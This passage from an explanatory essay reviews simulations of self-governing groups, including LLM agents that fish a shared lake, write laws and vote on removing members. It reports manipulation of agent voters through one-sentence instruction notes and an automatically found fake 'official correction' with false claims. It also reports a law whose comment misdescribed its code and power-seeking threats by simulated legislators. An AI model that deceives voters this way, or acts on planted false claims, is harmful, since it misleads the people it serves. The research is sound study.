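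Attendance could explain at least part of the pattern. If all 100 agents attended, the side with 51 members would win every time. If a random 60 attend, that side outnumbers the other about 52 per cent of the time, is outnumbered about 33 per cent of the time, and ties otherwise. If the losing side then loses a member, the winners go into the next vote with a larger lead. When this is repeated with 60 per cent attendance until one side has gone, the side that started larger wins roughly four times in five, and slightly more often with 66 per cent attendance. That is still below Pitt and Mertzani's figures, so their procedure must differ in some way, but it shows how a lead of two can grow.

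On this interpretation, a higher quorum mainly stops a minority from winning when the majority stays at home, but it gives no protection against the majority. The percentages for the two sides also add up to 100, so they show only who won, not how many votes it took. This matters because a rule that delayed the purge for years would have helped the minority even if the larger side eventually won.

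Pitt and Mertzani conclude that a group should keep disputes about who gets what separate from the question of who is a citizen. This seems right, for the same reason that the cooperative had to protect its expulsion clause. But the experiment does not test how well entrenchment works. If the program forbids votes on citizenship, it guarantees that no agent can lose its citizenship that way. A more informative experiment would entrench citizenship and let the larger faction look for other ways to harm the smaller one, such as a subscription that only type B has to pay.

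In a 2018 talk on these experiments, Pitt claimed that they show how a system founded on basic democracy can reduce the risks of oligarchy, autocracy and majoritarian tyranny. The results he presented support the weaker claim that such a system can fail in several ways when one of its protections is missing or stands alone. Pitt and colleagues described the wider programme of simulations as "preliminary studies".

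### Turning Ostrom's principles into a program

SimDemopolis builds on earlier work in which researchers turned findings about real communities into software. Computers that share processing time, battery power or memory can overuse these resources much as fishers can overuse a fishery, and in an open network no central controller can stop them. Julia Schaumeier, Alexander Artikis and Pitt (2012) therefore gave such a network rules based on Ostrom's design principles. According to the abstract, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Engineering Self-Organising Electronic Institutions*, they cared less about finding the best division of the resource than a way of dividing it that would last.

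Pitt and Diaconescu explain in *The Algorithmic Governance of Common-Pool Resources* how the three researchers did this. The researchers took the first six of the eight principles, from clear boundaries to quick settlement of disputes, and wrote each as a set of logical statements about actions and their effects. For the cooperative, one statement might be that a member who has contributed this round may ask for a share, and another that a member who takes more than the committee granted has committed an offence. The researchers then translated the statements into Prolog, a programming language that can run logical statements directly, so the written rules were also the working program.

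This let them switch each principle on or off. They began with few principles and added more in successive experiments. The more principles the program included, the better the agents sustained the resource and the more members the institution retained.

The agreement with Ostrom is encouraging, but the simulation did not test her findings about people. The programmers decided what each principle meant and how agents would cheat. If some agents take more than their share and nothing stops them, adding monitors and penalties is very likely to help. The two principles they left out concern a group's relations with outside authorities and with larger organisations. Those relations mattered a great deal at Alanya, where national law let the fishers run their own affairs, and on Croatian Wikipedia, where help eventually came from outside. On the P2P Foundation's page, David Bollier, who writes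 about commons, welcomed the attempt but did not think it had identified the "secrets" of engineering a digital commons.

A program also needs an exact definition of fairness, since Ostrom's principles assume that people who choose their own rules will choose ones they consider fair. Pitt, Busquets and Macbeth drew on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who listed seven traditional standards for dividing things: equality, need, ability, effort, productivity, usefulness to society, and supply and demand. Rescher thought none was enough by itself. In the simulation, the program ranked the agents asking for resources by each relevant standard, then combined the rankings with a weighted Borda count, in which an agent earns points for its place in each ranking.

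Suppose three members, Ann, Ben and Cal, want the same repair money. Ranked by need, the order is Ann, Ben, Cal. Ranked by effort, it is Ben, Cal, Ann. First place earns two points, second place one and last place none. If both standards count equally, Ben wins with three points to Ann's two and Cal's one. If need counts three times as much as effort, Ann wins with six points to Ben's five. Whoever controls the weights can therefore choose between Ann and Ben without tampering with the count. In the simulation, the agents set the weights themselves.

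There was never enough for everyone at once, but there was enough over time. Pitt and Diaconescu report that the division could look very unfair by the Gini index in any one round and still be very fair over many rounds. It could also be fairer than random allocation, rationing or a simple queue. The committee rota shows the same pattern, since it has a Gini index of 0.9 after one round and 0 after ten. A group that judges fairness one round at a time could therefore abolish an arrangement that treats everyone equally well over many rounds.

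### Deciding every time or agreeing in advance

Taking part in every decision uses up members' time. In *Social Deliberation vs. Social Contracts in Self-Governing Voluntary Organisations* (2024), Scott, Mertzani and colleagues studied when a standing agreement could replace repeated discussion. Their simulated agents ride "megabikes", bicycles with many seats, and look for boxes of energy while avoiding a threat. Everyone on a bike has to agree where to go. An agent saves energy by letting the others pedal, but if they all do this, the bike stops and they die.

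At the start of each series of rounds, the agents choose a bike, agree on its rules and pick a leader. In each round, they select a box, pedal towards it, divide what they find, and may expel a rider or admit a new one. Discussing all this every time is slow. Scott and colleagues therefore let the riders adopt rules that rule out some choices in advance. One example allows a box at distance d with payoff p only if

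d ≤ 100 and p ≥ 1.5d.

The program stores such a rule as a small table of numbers, so riders can set a limit of 50 by changing one entry. Suppose the bike can reach three boxes: one 60 away and worth 80 units of energy, one 40 away and worth 70, and one 120 away and worth 300. Only the box at 40 satisfies both conditions, so the riders can set off without a vote. But the rule excludes the best box, the one at 120, which offers 2.5 units of energy for each unit of distance, against 1.75 for the one they chose.

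Negotiating the rules once per series can save a great deal of time. Scott and colleagues simulated 100 series of 100 rounds each. If the riders discussed six matters in every round, they would hold 60,000 discussions, compared with 100 negotiations if they set the rules once per series. Each negotiation would take longer than a single discussion because the riders would have to settle everything at once, so the saving in time would be smaller than the difference between these totals implies.

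In one experiment, Scott and colleagues measured the program's speed with 1 to 1,000 rules and 1 to 32 agents. They labelled each rule with the kind of action it governs so that the program could skip irrelevant rules. With five kinds of action, it ran about five times as fast. This matters to people building such systems because earlier versions of Demopolis changed their rules slowly, but it doesn't show whether the rules are good.

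Another experiment compared changeable rules with fixed ones. At first, 100 agents could consider only boxes within 1,000 units. In some runs they could not change this limit. In others, agents with less than half their maximum energy proposed each turn to extend it by 5 per cent, and those with more than half proposed to shorten it by the same percentage. With no boxes, agents survived for about 20 rounds either way. With 2.5 boxes per agent, they survived for about 80 rounds if they could change the limit. If they could not, they used up the nearby boxes and survived for about 40 rounds.

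The design made this result very likely, so it is weaker support for loose rules than it seems. The fixed limit kept hungry agents from boxes they needed, and the only change they could make was the one that would help. No agent could gain by changing the rule at the others' expense, so capture was impossible. The experiment therefore measures what a group loses when its rules are too tight, but not the risks of rules that are too loose. A fixed limit of 2,000 might also have worked well, although founders who did not know how scarce the boxes would be could hardly have chosen it in advance.

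Scott and colleagues have not yet directly compared standing agreements with discussion. They plan to let one set of agents discuss every decision and give another set standing agreements, then count how many riders leave or lose their seats in each. They would regard a standing agreement as a good substitute if it led to at most about 10 per cent more departures than discussion did. They nevertheless conclude that they have demonstrated "the improved performance of social contracts over social deliberation". They have shown that agreements need fewer discussions, but not that they lead to equally good decisions.

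Their design also moves rule-checking from the riders to a central server. They say nobody can coerce the server into returning a false result, but in a real group somebody runs the server, and that person could be coerced. In the attack on Beanstalk, programs carried out a thief's proposal, which shows that someone can use the rules to rob the members even when a computer follows them correctly.

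### What a simulation can rule out

A simulation is most useful for finding failures. If someone claims that a duty to share the roles is enough to prevent oligarchy, a single run in which a well-connected agent appoints its friends refutes the claim. The refutation holds even if the agents do not closely resemble people, as long as real members could do the same thing under the same rules.

Founders can look for such failures systematically by writing a program in which 51 of the cooperative's members always vote together. The program would try every sequence of votes the rules allow and report any that ends with a member losing his share or his vote. It would quickly find the two-vote expulsion, and it might also find sequences that nobody had thought of.

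A successful run proves much less, because the agents can only do what their programmer allowed. The agents in the SimDemopolis experiments do not open fake accounts, borrow a billion dollars for a few seconds or organise on Discord. If a simulated group survives 10,000 rounds, the founders know only that it can survive the kinds of misconduct they included.

Founders should also check whether a result depends on numbers chosen for convenience. The detection threshold of 0.8 comes entirely from the payoffs of 5 for abuse and 1 for compliance. If a representative earns w by complying, g by getting away with abuse, and nothing if he gets caught, the probability of detection, d, has to reach 1 − w/g. Doubling w to 2 lowers the threshold to 0.6, while doubling g to 10 raises it to 0.9. On the cooperative's committee, an honest member gets 30 units a round, and one who helps to divert a third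 of the pool gets 220, so the threshold is about 0.86. Founders should estimate these payoffs for their own group rather than copy 0.8 into a rulebook.

Varying a simulation's numbers won't correct wrong assumptions about how people behave. Many students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments punished cheats at their own expense, but simulated agents that care only about their payoffs won't. Nor will they refuse a profitable betrayal out of loyalty or attack a generous member out of spite. Leaving out these behaviors could make a set of rules look better or worse than it is.

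The simulations described here have barely been checked against real communities. Pitt and Mertzani do not compare SimDemopolis's results with records from any actual group, and Scott and colleagues tested the Megabike only with software. Pitt and Diaconescu say that the executable institutions "are not models of how human social systems work", because the purpose was to build better computer networks. These institutions therefore cannot be used as evidence about real communities, though failing to match one would not be a flaw in them.

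Pitt and colleagues point out that historians have described Athenian procedures in enough detail for a programmer to turn them into algorithms. This shows that the descriptions are precise, but not that a simulation based on them behaves as Athens did. To test that, researchers would have to compare its results with events in Athens that they had not built into the program.

Laboratory experiments with people provide some evidence about the delegation game. In one public goods experiment, groups elected a member who decided how much everyone had to contribute. They tended to choose people who had contributed generously before, and they almost always removed anyone who made the others pay while contributing nothing. Citizens in the delegation game behave the same way when they can see what their representative did. But contributions are easy to compare in a laboratory, and a cooperative may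 not find out for years what its treasurer has been doing.

Pitt and Diaconescu also describe a prototype for open-plan offices that treats a pleasant atmosphere as a shared resource. The workers decide what counts as antisocial behaviour, and the system helps them report it, apologise and forgive. Testing rules this way on a small group of real people would show how they react to being watched and corrected, which a simulation with programmed agents cannot show.

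Existing data allow larger tests. Shaw and Hill's 683 wikis became less likely to appoint new administrators as they grew. A researcher could give simulated wikis the same sizes and rules, without programming in that decline, and see whether appointments fall by a similar amount. If they did, founders would have more reason to trust the program's predictions about rules that no wiki has tried.

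## Letting software agents write and vote on their own rules

The agents in SimDemopolis and on the megabikes could make only the moves their programmers gave them. An LLM agent, a program that acts through a large language model, can read a description of a situation, argue about it and propose a rule that no programmer foresaw. Researchers have begun to test whether groups of these agents can govern themselves, and some designers already want agents to write the rules of online markets.

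### Five agents and a shared lake

In 2024, Giorgio Piatti and colleagues published GovSim, a simulation in which LLM agents fish in the same lake and have to limit their catch so that the fish can recover. The agents can talk to one another but cannot make binding rules. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) built a version called GovSim-SelfGovern in which they can make such rules.

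Each round, five agents decide how much to catch, discuss the result and may propose laws written as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, fine members, collect or pay out money, or remove a member. The system tries each law on a copy of the lake and rejects it if it breaks a basic limit, for instance by creating money from nothing. The agent that proposed it then has two chances to fix it. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, but not the program. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round until the agents repeal or amend it.

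The fish that remain after the catch double, up to the lake's capacity:

next stock = min(capacity, 2 × (stock − total catch)),

where the stock cannot fall below zero. A full lake can therefore give up half its capacity every round without shrinking. Each agent needs 7 units a round for 12 rounds, so the five together need 35. Savings can cover a shortfall, but an agent that runs out of savings starves and leaves the game for good.

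| Level of scarcity | Capacity of the lake | Catch it can sustain | What five agents need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | Falls from 100 to 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal | Falls from 100 to 56 | 28 | 35 |

All five agents can survive under duress if they save enough of the early surplus, but under fatal scarcity the lake eventually feeds only four. If five agents each take 7 fish from a full lake of 56, the remaining 21 double to 42. The next catch leaves 7, which double to 14, so most of the agents go hungry in the third round. Four agents could take 28 fish a round indefinitely.

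### What self-rule changed

Rehm tested eight language models from four companies, running each one five times per condition. A run counted as intact if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if it had removed some members. Under abundance, 21 of 40 groups that could only talk stayed intact, compared with 30 of 40 that could also make laws.

Rehm matched each run that had laws to one without them, using the same model and random seed for both. The outcomes differed in 15 pairs, and the group with laws did better in 12 of them. If lawmaking made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3.5 per cent of the time (p = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, and correcting for the extra chances of a false positive raises the p-value to .211, so the gain is promising but could still be luck.

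The effect of laws also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, no groups stayed intact without laws, but four of five did with them. With Mistral Small 4, adding laws reduced the number of intact groups from three to one. A single model played all five members in each run, so these groups were more uniform than groups of people, or of agents from different owners, would be.

Self-rule brought no significant gain when fish were scarce. Under duress, two of 40 groups stayed intact with or without laws. Under fatal scarcity, one group with laws stayed intact and none without laws did. Rehm blames much of this on the agents' refusal to remove anyone. That cannot be the whole explanation, because under duress no one had to be removed. Even with laws, groups under duress took more than the lake could sustain in about half their rounds.

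### When the lake cannot feed everyone

Rehm tried three other arrangements under fatal scarcity. In the first, one agent could enact laws without a vote. In the second, the agents could use extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering. In the third, the common treasury started with 100 units, which the agents could spend only by passing a law.

| Arrangement under fatal scarcity | Intact runs out of 40 | Average members left in runs that lasted 12 rounds |
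|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 (2.5%) | 1.8 |
| Single lawmaker | 6 (15.0%) | 1.7 |
| Majority vote with extended reasoning | 11 (27.5%) | 2.2 |
| Majority vote with a starting reserve | 11 (27.5%) | 4.3 |

Extended reasoning and the reserve each produced 11 intact runs, but in different ways. At its lowest capacity, the lake falls short by 7 units a round, or 84 over 12 rounds, so a reserve of 100 can cover the gap if the agents fish carefully. Ten of the 11 intact groups with a reserve kept all five members. With extended reasoning, all 11 intact groups removed at least one member, and groups often shrank further than they needed to. Those that lasted had about two members left on average, although the lake could feed four.

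Whether a single lawmaker succeeded depended almost entirely on which model it was. Four of the six intact runs used Qwen 3.5 122B and two used Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the other six models failed every time. The improvement over majority vote was not statistically significant. Single lawmakers also passed slightly fewer laws per run than voting groups, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the vote.

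Agents wrote many laws to remove members but rarely passed them. In the ordinary voting groups under fatal scarcity, they considered 118 laws whose preview named somebody to remove, and passed two. Most of the 118 would have removed at least two members. Agents facing removal voted in favour 6 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who would have stayed.

The one intact run under ordinary majority vote shows that majority approval can mean little. Members voted three to two to remove four of the five, including the law's author, and the last agent fished alone. A comment in the program described a fair lottery, but the program favoured whoever had served for the shortest time. All five had served equally long, so list order presumably decided who stayed. The voters could not have noticed the difference because they had not seen the program.

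### Why voters approve a removal that comes later

Some removal laws fared better because they depended on a condition the lake did not yet meet, such as a very low fish stock, so the preview showed nobody leaving. To study this, Rehm took one such law from an earlier run and asked the eight models to vote on altered copies. The law limits catches when fish are scarce and suspends any member who cannot reach 7 units.

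When the condition for removing a member was already met, and the preview named who would go, 8 per cent of ballots approved the law. When the law would act only once the stock fell to 10, 55 per cent did. Two thirds of the written reasons for votes on this deferred version mentioned the removal, so the voters had not overlooked it. Showing them the full program instead of a summary raised that share to 80 per cent. It also lowered approval of the immediate and deferred versions alike, and of a harmless version that protected the weakest member, so it did not close the gap between the first two.

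The two versions differ in more than presentation, though Rehm treats them as the same removal, because an immediate removal is certain and a deferred one may never happen. Agents passed 66 deferred removal laws in the full game, and only 24 were followed by a removal. A voter could therefore have good reason to prefer the deferred version.

A follow-up experiment tested the effects of the name and the delay separately. When Rehm left the deferred law unchanged but told voters whom it would remove, approval fell from 55 to 33 per cent. For an immediate removal, giving the number of victims instead of a name raised approval from 9 to 15 per cent. The delay therefore mattered more than the name. Naming mostly changed the votes of the agents who would be removed, cutting their approval of a deferred removal by 39 percentage points, compared with about 6 points among other voters.

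Voters can be fairer when they are uncertain whom a rule will hurt. Buchanan and Tullock wanted people to choose a constitution before they knew whether its rules would help or hurt them. But a proposer who can predict whom a rule will hurt can use a condition to conceal this from other voters. The cooperative's committee might propose suspending anyone who owes 20 units if savings ever fall below 1,000, knowing that its critics are the members most likely to owe money. Because savings are still above 1,000, a preview based on today's accounts would show no suspensions.

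The founders could test each proposed law against several bad futures as well as the present, which is easy when the law is a program. They could also require another vote before anyone loses membership, but that would delay removals when delay is most harmful. In Rehm's runs under fatal scarcity, all seven groups that first removed somebody in the first three rounds stayed intact, compared with one of six that waited until much later. These numbers are small, and the groups that acted sooner may already have been healthier.

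### How one sentence can move a bloc of votes

In another experiment, Rehm kept a removal law fixed and changed only a note at the top of the voters' instructions. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal in 34 per cent of ballots without a note. A note praising sacrifice and promising a reward through the group's survival raised this to 91 per cent, while one telling agents to put their own survival first lowered it to 2.5 per cent.

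Anyone who writes the instructions for many members could therefore control a bloc without persuading or paying them. If 40 of the cooperative's 100 members were agents that responded this strongly to another motion, changing one note could raise their votes in favour from about 14 to 36. The sacrifice note combined several kinds of pressure, so a milder one would probably have less effect.

Outsiders may be able to do something similar. Rehm used an automated search to find a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to approve a removal when there were plenty of fish. The search produced a fake official correction, which falsely claimed that the lake was failing, that the victim had agreed to go and that help was waiting. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37. Rehm tried this on only one model. Because the message relied on false claims, a group could partly protect itself by letting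 voters check such claims against its records.

Written procedures partly restrained the agents. When a note allowed the group to remove a member only after a documented offence, public evidence and an earlier warning, approval for removing another agent fell from 50 to 22.5 per cent. This was a larger drop than when voters learned that the removed agent would not survive. But the proposed law met none of the three conditions, so more than a fifth of the ballots approved a removal that broke the rules. A group with software voters would do better to have its voting program block such a proposal than to rely on the voters to reject it.

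### A charter and a mediator

A charter for LLM agents can work much like Rehm's notes, since designers may just add it to the agents' instructions. *Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) did this in a simulated society of 17 agents: ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, a news outlet and a mediator. Over ten legislative sessions, the agents faced a 40 per cent budget shortfall and then a water shortage, with rumours that a council member was diverting supplies to allies.

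In the least restricted version, the agents had minimal rules and debated freely. Another version added a charter that told legislators and the executive to include minorities, state the trade-offs in their decisions and put public welfare first. A further version also had the mediator summarise the arguments and suggest compromises.

Srinivasan and Patapati measured power-seeking with a program that searched speeches, bills and news reports for phrases in eight categories, such as proposals to ban the minority from a debate or bypass the legislature, and gave more weight to more serious phrases. The average score fell from 1.85 with minimal rules to 0.92 with the charter and 0.45 with both the charter and the mediator. Two policies passed with minimal rules, six with the charter, and nine with both.

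If these results hold up, they complicate the dilemma between freedom to act together and resistance to capture, because the more restricted societies made more decisions. The restrictions may have stopped members from wasting time on threats and procedural tricks. In the least restricted version, one legislator threatened to gut her colleagues' local projects unless they passed her bill, and the society became deadlocked.

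However, the index counts what agents say, so a charter that tells them to talk about minorities and welfare could lower the score without changing their goals. A legislator who quietly gave contracts to friends might not raise it at all. The designers also wrote the characters to cause trouble, giving each a traumatic past, hidden aims and trigger words. One trigger was "emergency powers", and the index counted emergency overreach. Some of the power-seeking that the charter reduced may therefore have come from how the characters were written.

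Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that they ran each version with only a few random seeds. They did not report a version with the mediator but no charter, so the mediator's separate effect is unknown. The mediator also chose how to frame each compromise, so in a real group, whoever controlled the mediator would have some of the power of a committee that sets the order of votes.

### Small groups that change a convention

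A bloc that cannot win a vote may still change how a group behaves. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeatedly paired LLM agents and rewarded both partners if they chose the same name from a list. The groups settled on a common name without central direction. The researchers then added agents that always used a different name, and once there were enough of them, the rest of the group switched.

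The size of the minority needed to change a custom differed between models, so founders cannot rely on a single threshold. In a comparable experiment with people, published by Damon Centola and colleagues in 2018, a committed minority of about a quarter was enough. A quarter of the cooperative would lose a vote by 75 to 25, but it might change an informal custom, such as whether members report a neighbour who has not paid.

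These experiments are weaker evidence about rules that divide money. In the naming game, both partners gain by agreeing on any name, so an agent has little reason to resist a change, whereas a member who would lose 20 units a round has much more. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) also points out that the agents in the study by Ashery and colleagues were otherwise alike and had only two competing conventions.

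Lee and colleagues argue that no true society of agents exists yet. It would need a large population of autonomous members who pursue their own objectives under shared rules. Rehm's groups of five are too small to qualify. Lee and colleagues expect designers to face a problem much like the dilemma of the rules, because strict rules can suppress the agents' autonomy, while weak ones may not produce meaningful interaction. But they want to create societies that scientists can study, and they mostly assume the company running the platform will make the rules. They are less concerned with how members could stop that company, or one another, from abusing the rules.

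### Dividing power between agents, programs and people

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a constitution for agents that belong to different people and do business with one another across the internet. Agents write the laws as programs on a blockchain, as in a DAO. Other software carries out the work under those laws, and people judge misconduct. Every agent has a registered human owner, who can lose money if the agent breaks the rules.

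AgentCity has three levels of rules, which roughly match Ostrom's. People write the constitution and the procedures for making laws, carrying them out and judging disputes, and agents cannot change any of these. The agents decide only how to divide the work and what budgets, deadlines and quality standards to set. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this is self-government over tasks and not over institutions.

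Passing a law requires at least 60 per cent of the agents to take part. Each has one vote and ranks all the proposals. The system compares every pair of proposals and chooses the one that wins the most comparisons. It breaks ties by choosing the one whose worst defeat was narrowest. In the cooperative's choice between a roof, a boiler and a bonus, each option wins one comparison and loses one. The roof lost by 66 votes to 34 and the other two by 67 to 33, so the roof wins. The committee could no longer get the bonus by changing the order of the votes.

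Complete rankings also help expose blocs, because agents that vote together tend to submit similar lists. Ruan and Zhang concede that small blocs, or those that coordinate only on important votes, could escape notice. A bloc could also hide by agreeing on its first choice and shuffling the rest. Honest agents that run on the same model might rank proposals alike and come under suspicion.

The design leaves several posts worth capturing. Four kinds of "clerk" agent register members, run debates, supply evidence and turn decisions into programs, and Ruan and Zhang assume that the clerks are trustworthy. A human panel can freeze agents and amend the constitution. If the panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile, the design has no defence left.

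When Ruan and Zhang described AgentCity in April 2026, they had completed only small pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts. They listed 23 predictions for an experiment they had not yet run, with 200 agents and a bloc of five that would join halfway through. In September, Rehm wrote that AgentCity still had no completed evaluation. Its separation of powers is a detailed proposal, but there is no evidence yet that it resists capture.

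In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) draws on the American sociologist Talcott Parsons to identify the institutions a society of agents needs. Parsons held that every lasting society must secure resources, pursue common goals, hold its members together and pass on its values. Ruan divides each of these four functions into the same four parts, which gives 16 kinds of institution, then divides these again to make a checklist of 64 items. Ruan applied it to OpenClaw, software people use to run their own agents on the open internet, and found evidence of at most 19 per cent of the items. OpenClaw's users had built many technical tools but hardly any institutions for governing the agents.

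Such a list could remind founders to provide a court or a way of teaching newcomers the rules. Unlike AgentCity, it does not specify how many votes a law needs or who can dismiss a corrupt judge. The list comes from a general theory, whereas Ostrom drew her principles from communities that had lasted. No society of agents has existed long enough to show whether such societies need all 16 kinds of institution.

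Ruan discusses the objection that Parsons assumed societies tend to hold together, while competing agents may treat every institution as an obstacle to get around. Ruan replies that the list specifies what a society should have and does not predict that agents will comply. That is a fair defence, but it leaves founders to design enforcement for agents that look for ways to cheat.

### How much say software should have over the constitution

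Pitt, Mertzani and Ober argue against letting software agents participate without limits in constitutional choice. They accept these agents as members of self-governing systems, so the dispute is over how much power the agents should have.

Arithmetic supports some limit on agents' voting power. Suppose the cooperative's 100 human members admit 34 software agents with full votes, and changing a basic rule takes three quarters of all members, or 101 of 134 votes. If the agents all vote against a change, the people cannot make it even when all 100 agree. One owner could run all 34 agents, since copying a program is much easier than recruiting a person, and could direct all their votes with a single instruction.

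Mistakes are also harder to repair at the constitutional level. If agents badly rewrite the procedure for changing rules, the group is like Ashby's autopilot without a higher-level mechanism to correct it, and people may have to break the rules or leave.

The principle that those affected by rules should choose them does not settle whether agents should vote on them. In a group of only agents, excluding them from constitutional choice means that someone else governs them. In a group of people and agents, the rules may affect an agent mainly through its owner, who already has a vote. Giving the agent a vote would then effectively give the owner two votes.

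Rehm would explore letting agents rewrite the list of things their laws can do, at least in simulation. The argument is that founders cannot foresee every problem, and the agents may be the first to discover which basic rule is blocking them. Ruan and Zhang keep constitutional rules under human control for now, but they describe this boundary as a design choice and outline how agents could later amend some procedures. Neither project has tested a group in which people and software agents vote together.

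The cooperative could let agents propose and test constitutional changes but count only people's votes on them. The 34 agents then could not impose or block a change. People would still have to read the agents' proposals, and there could be many. Rehm's groups of five passed more than ten laws per run when they used extended reasoning. If most people stopped reading, the few who kept voting would decide on the constitution, perhaps with advice from their own agents.
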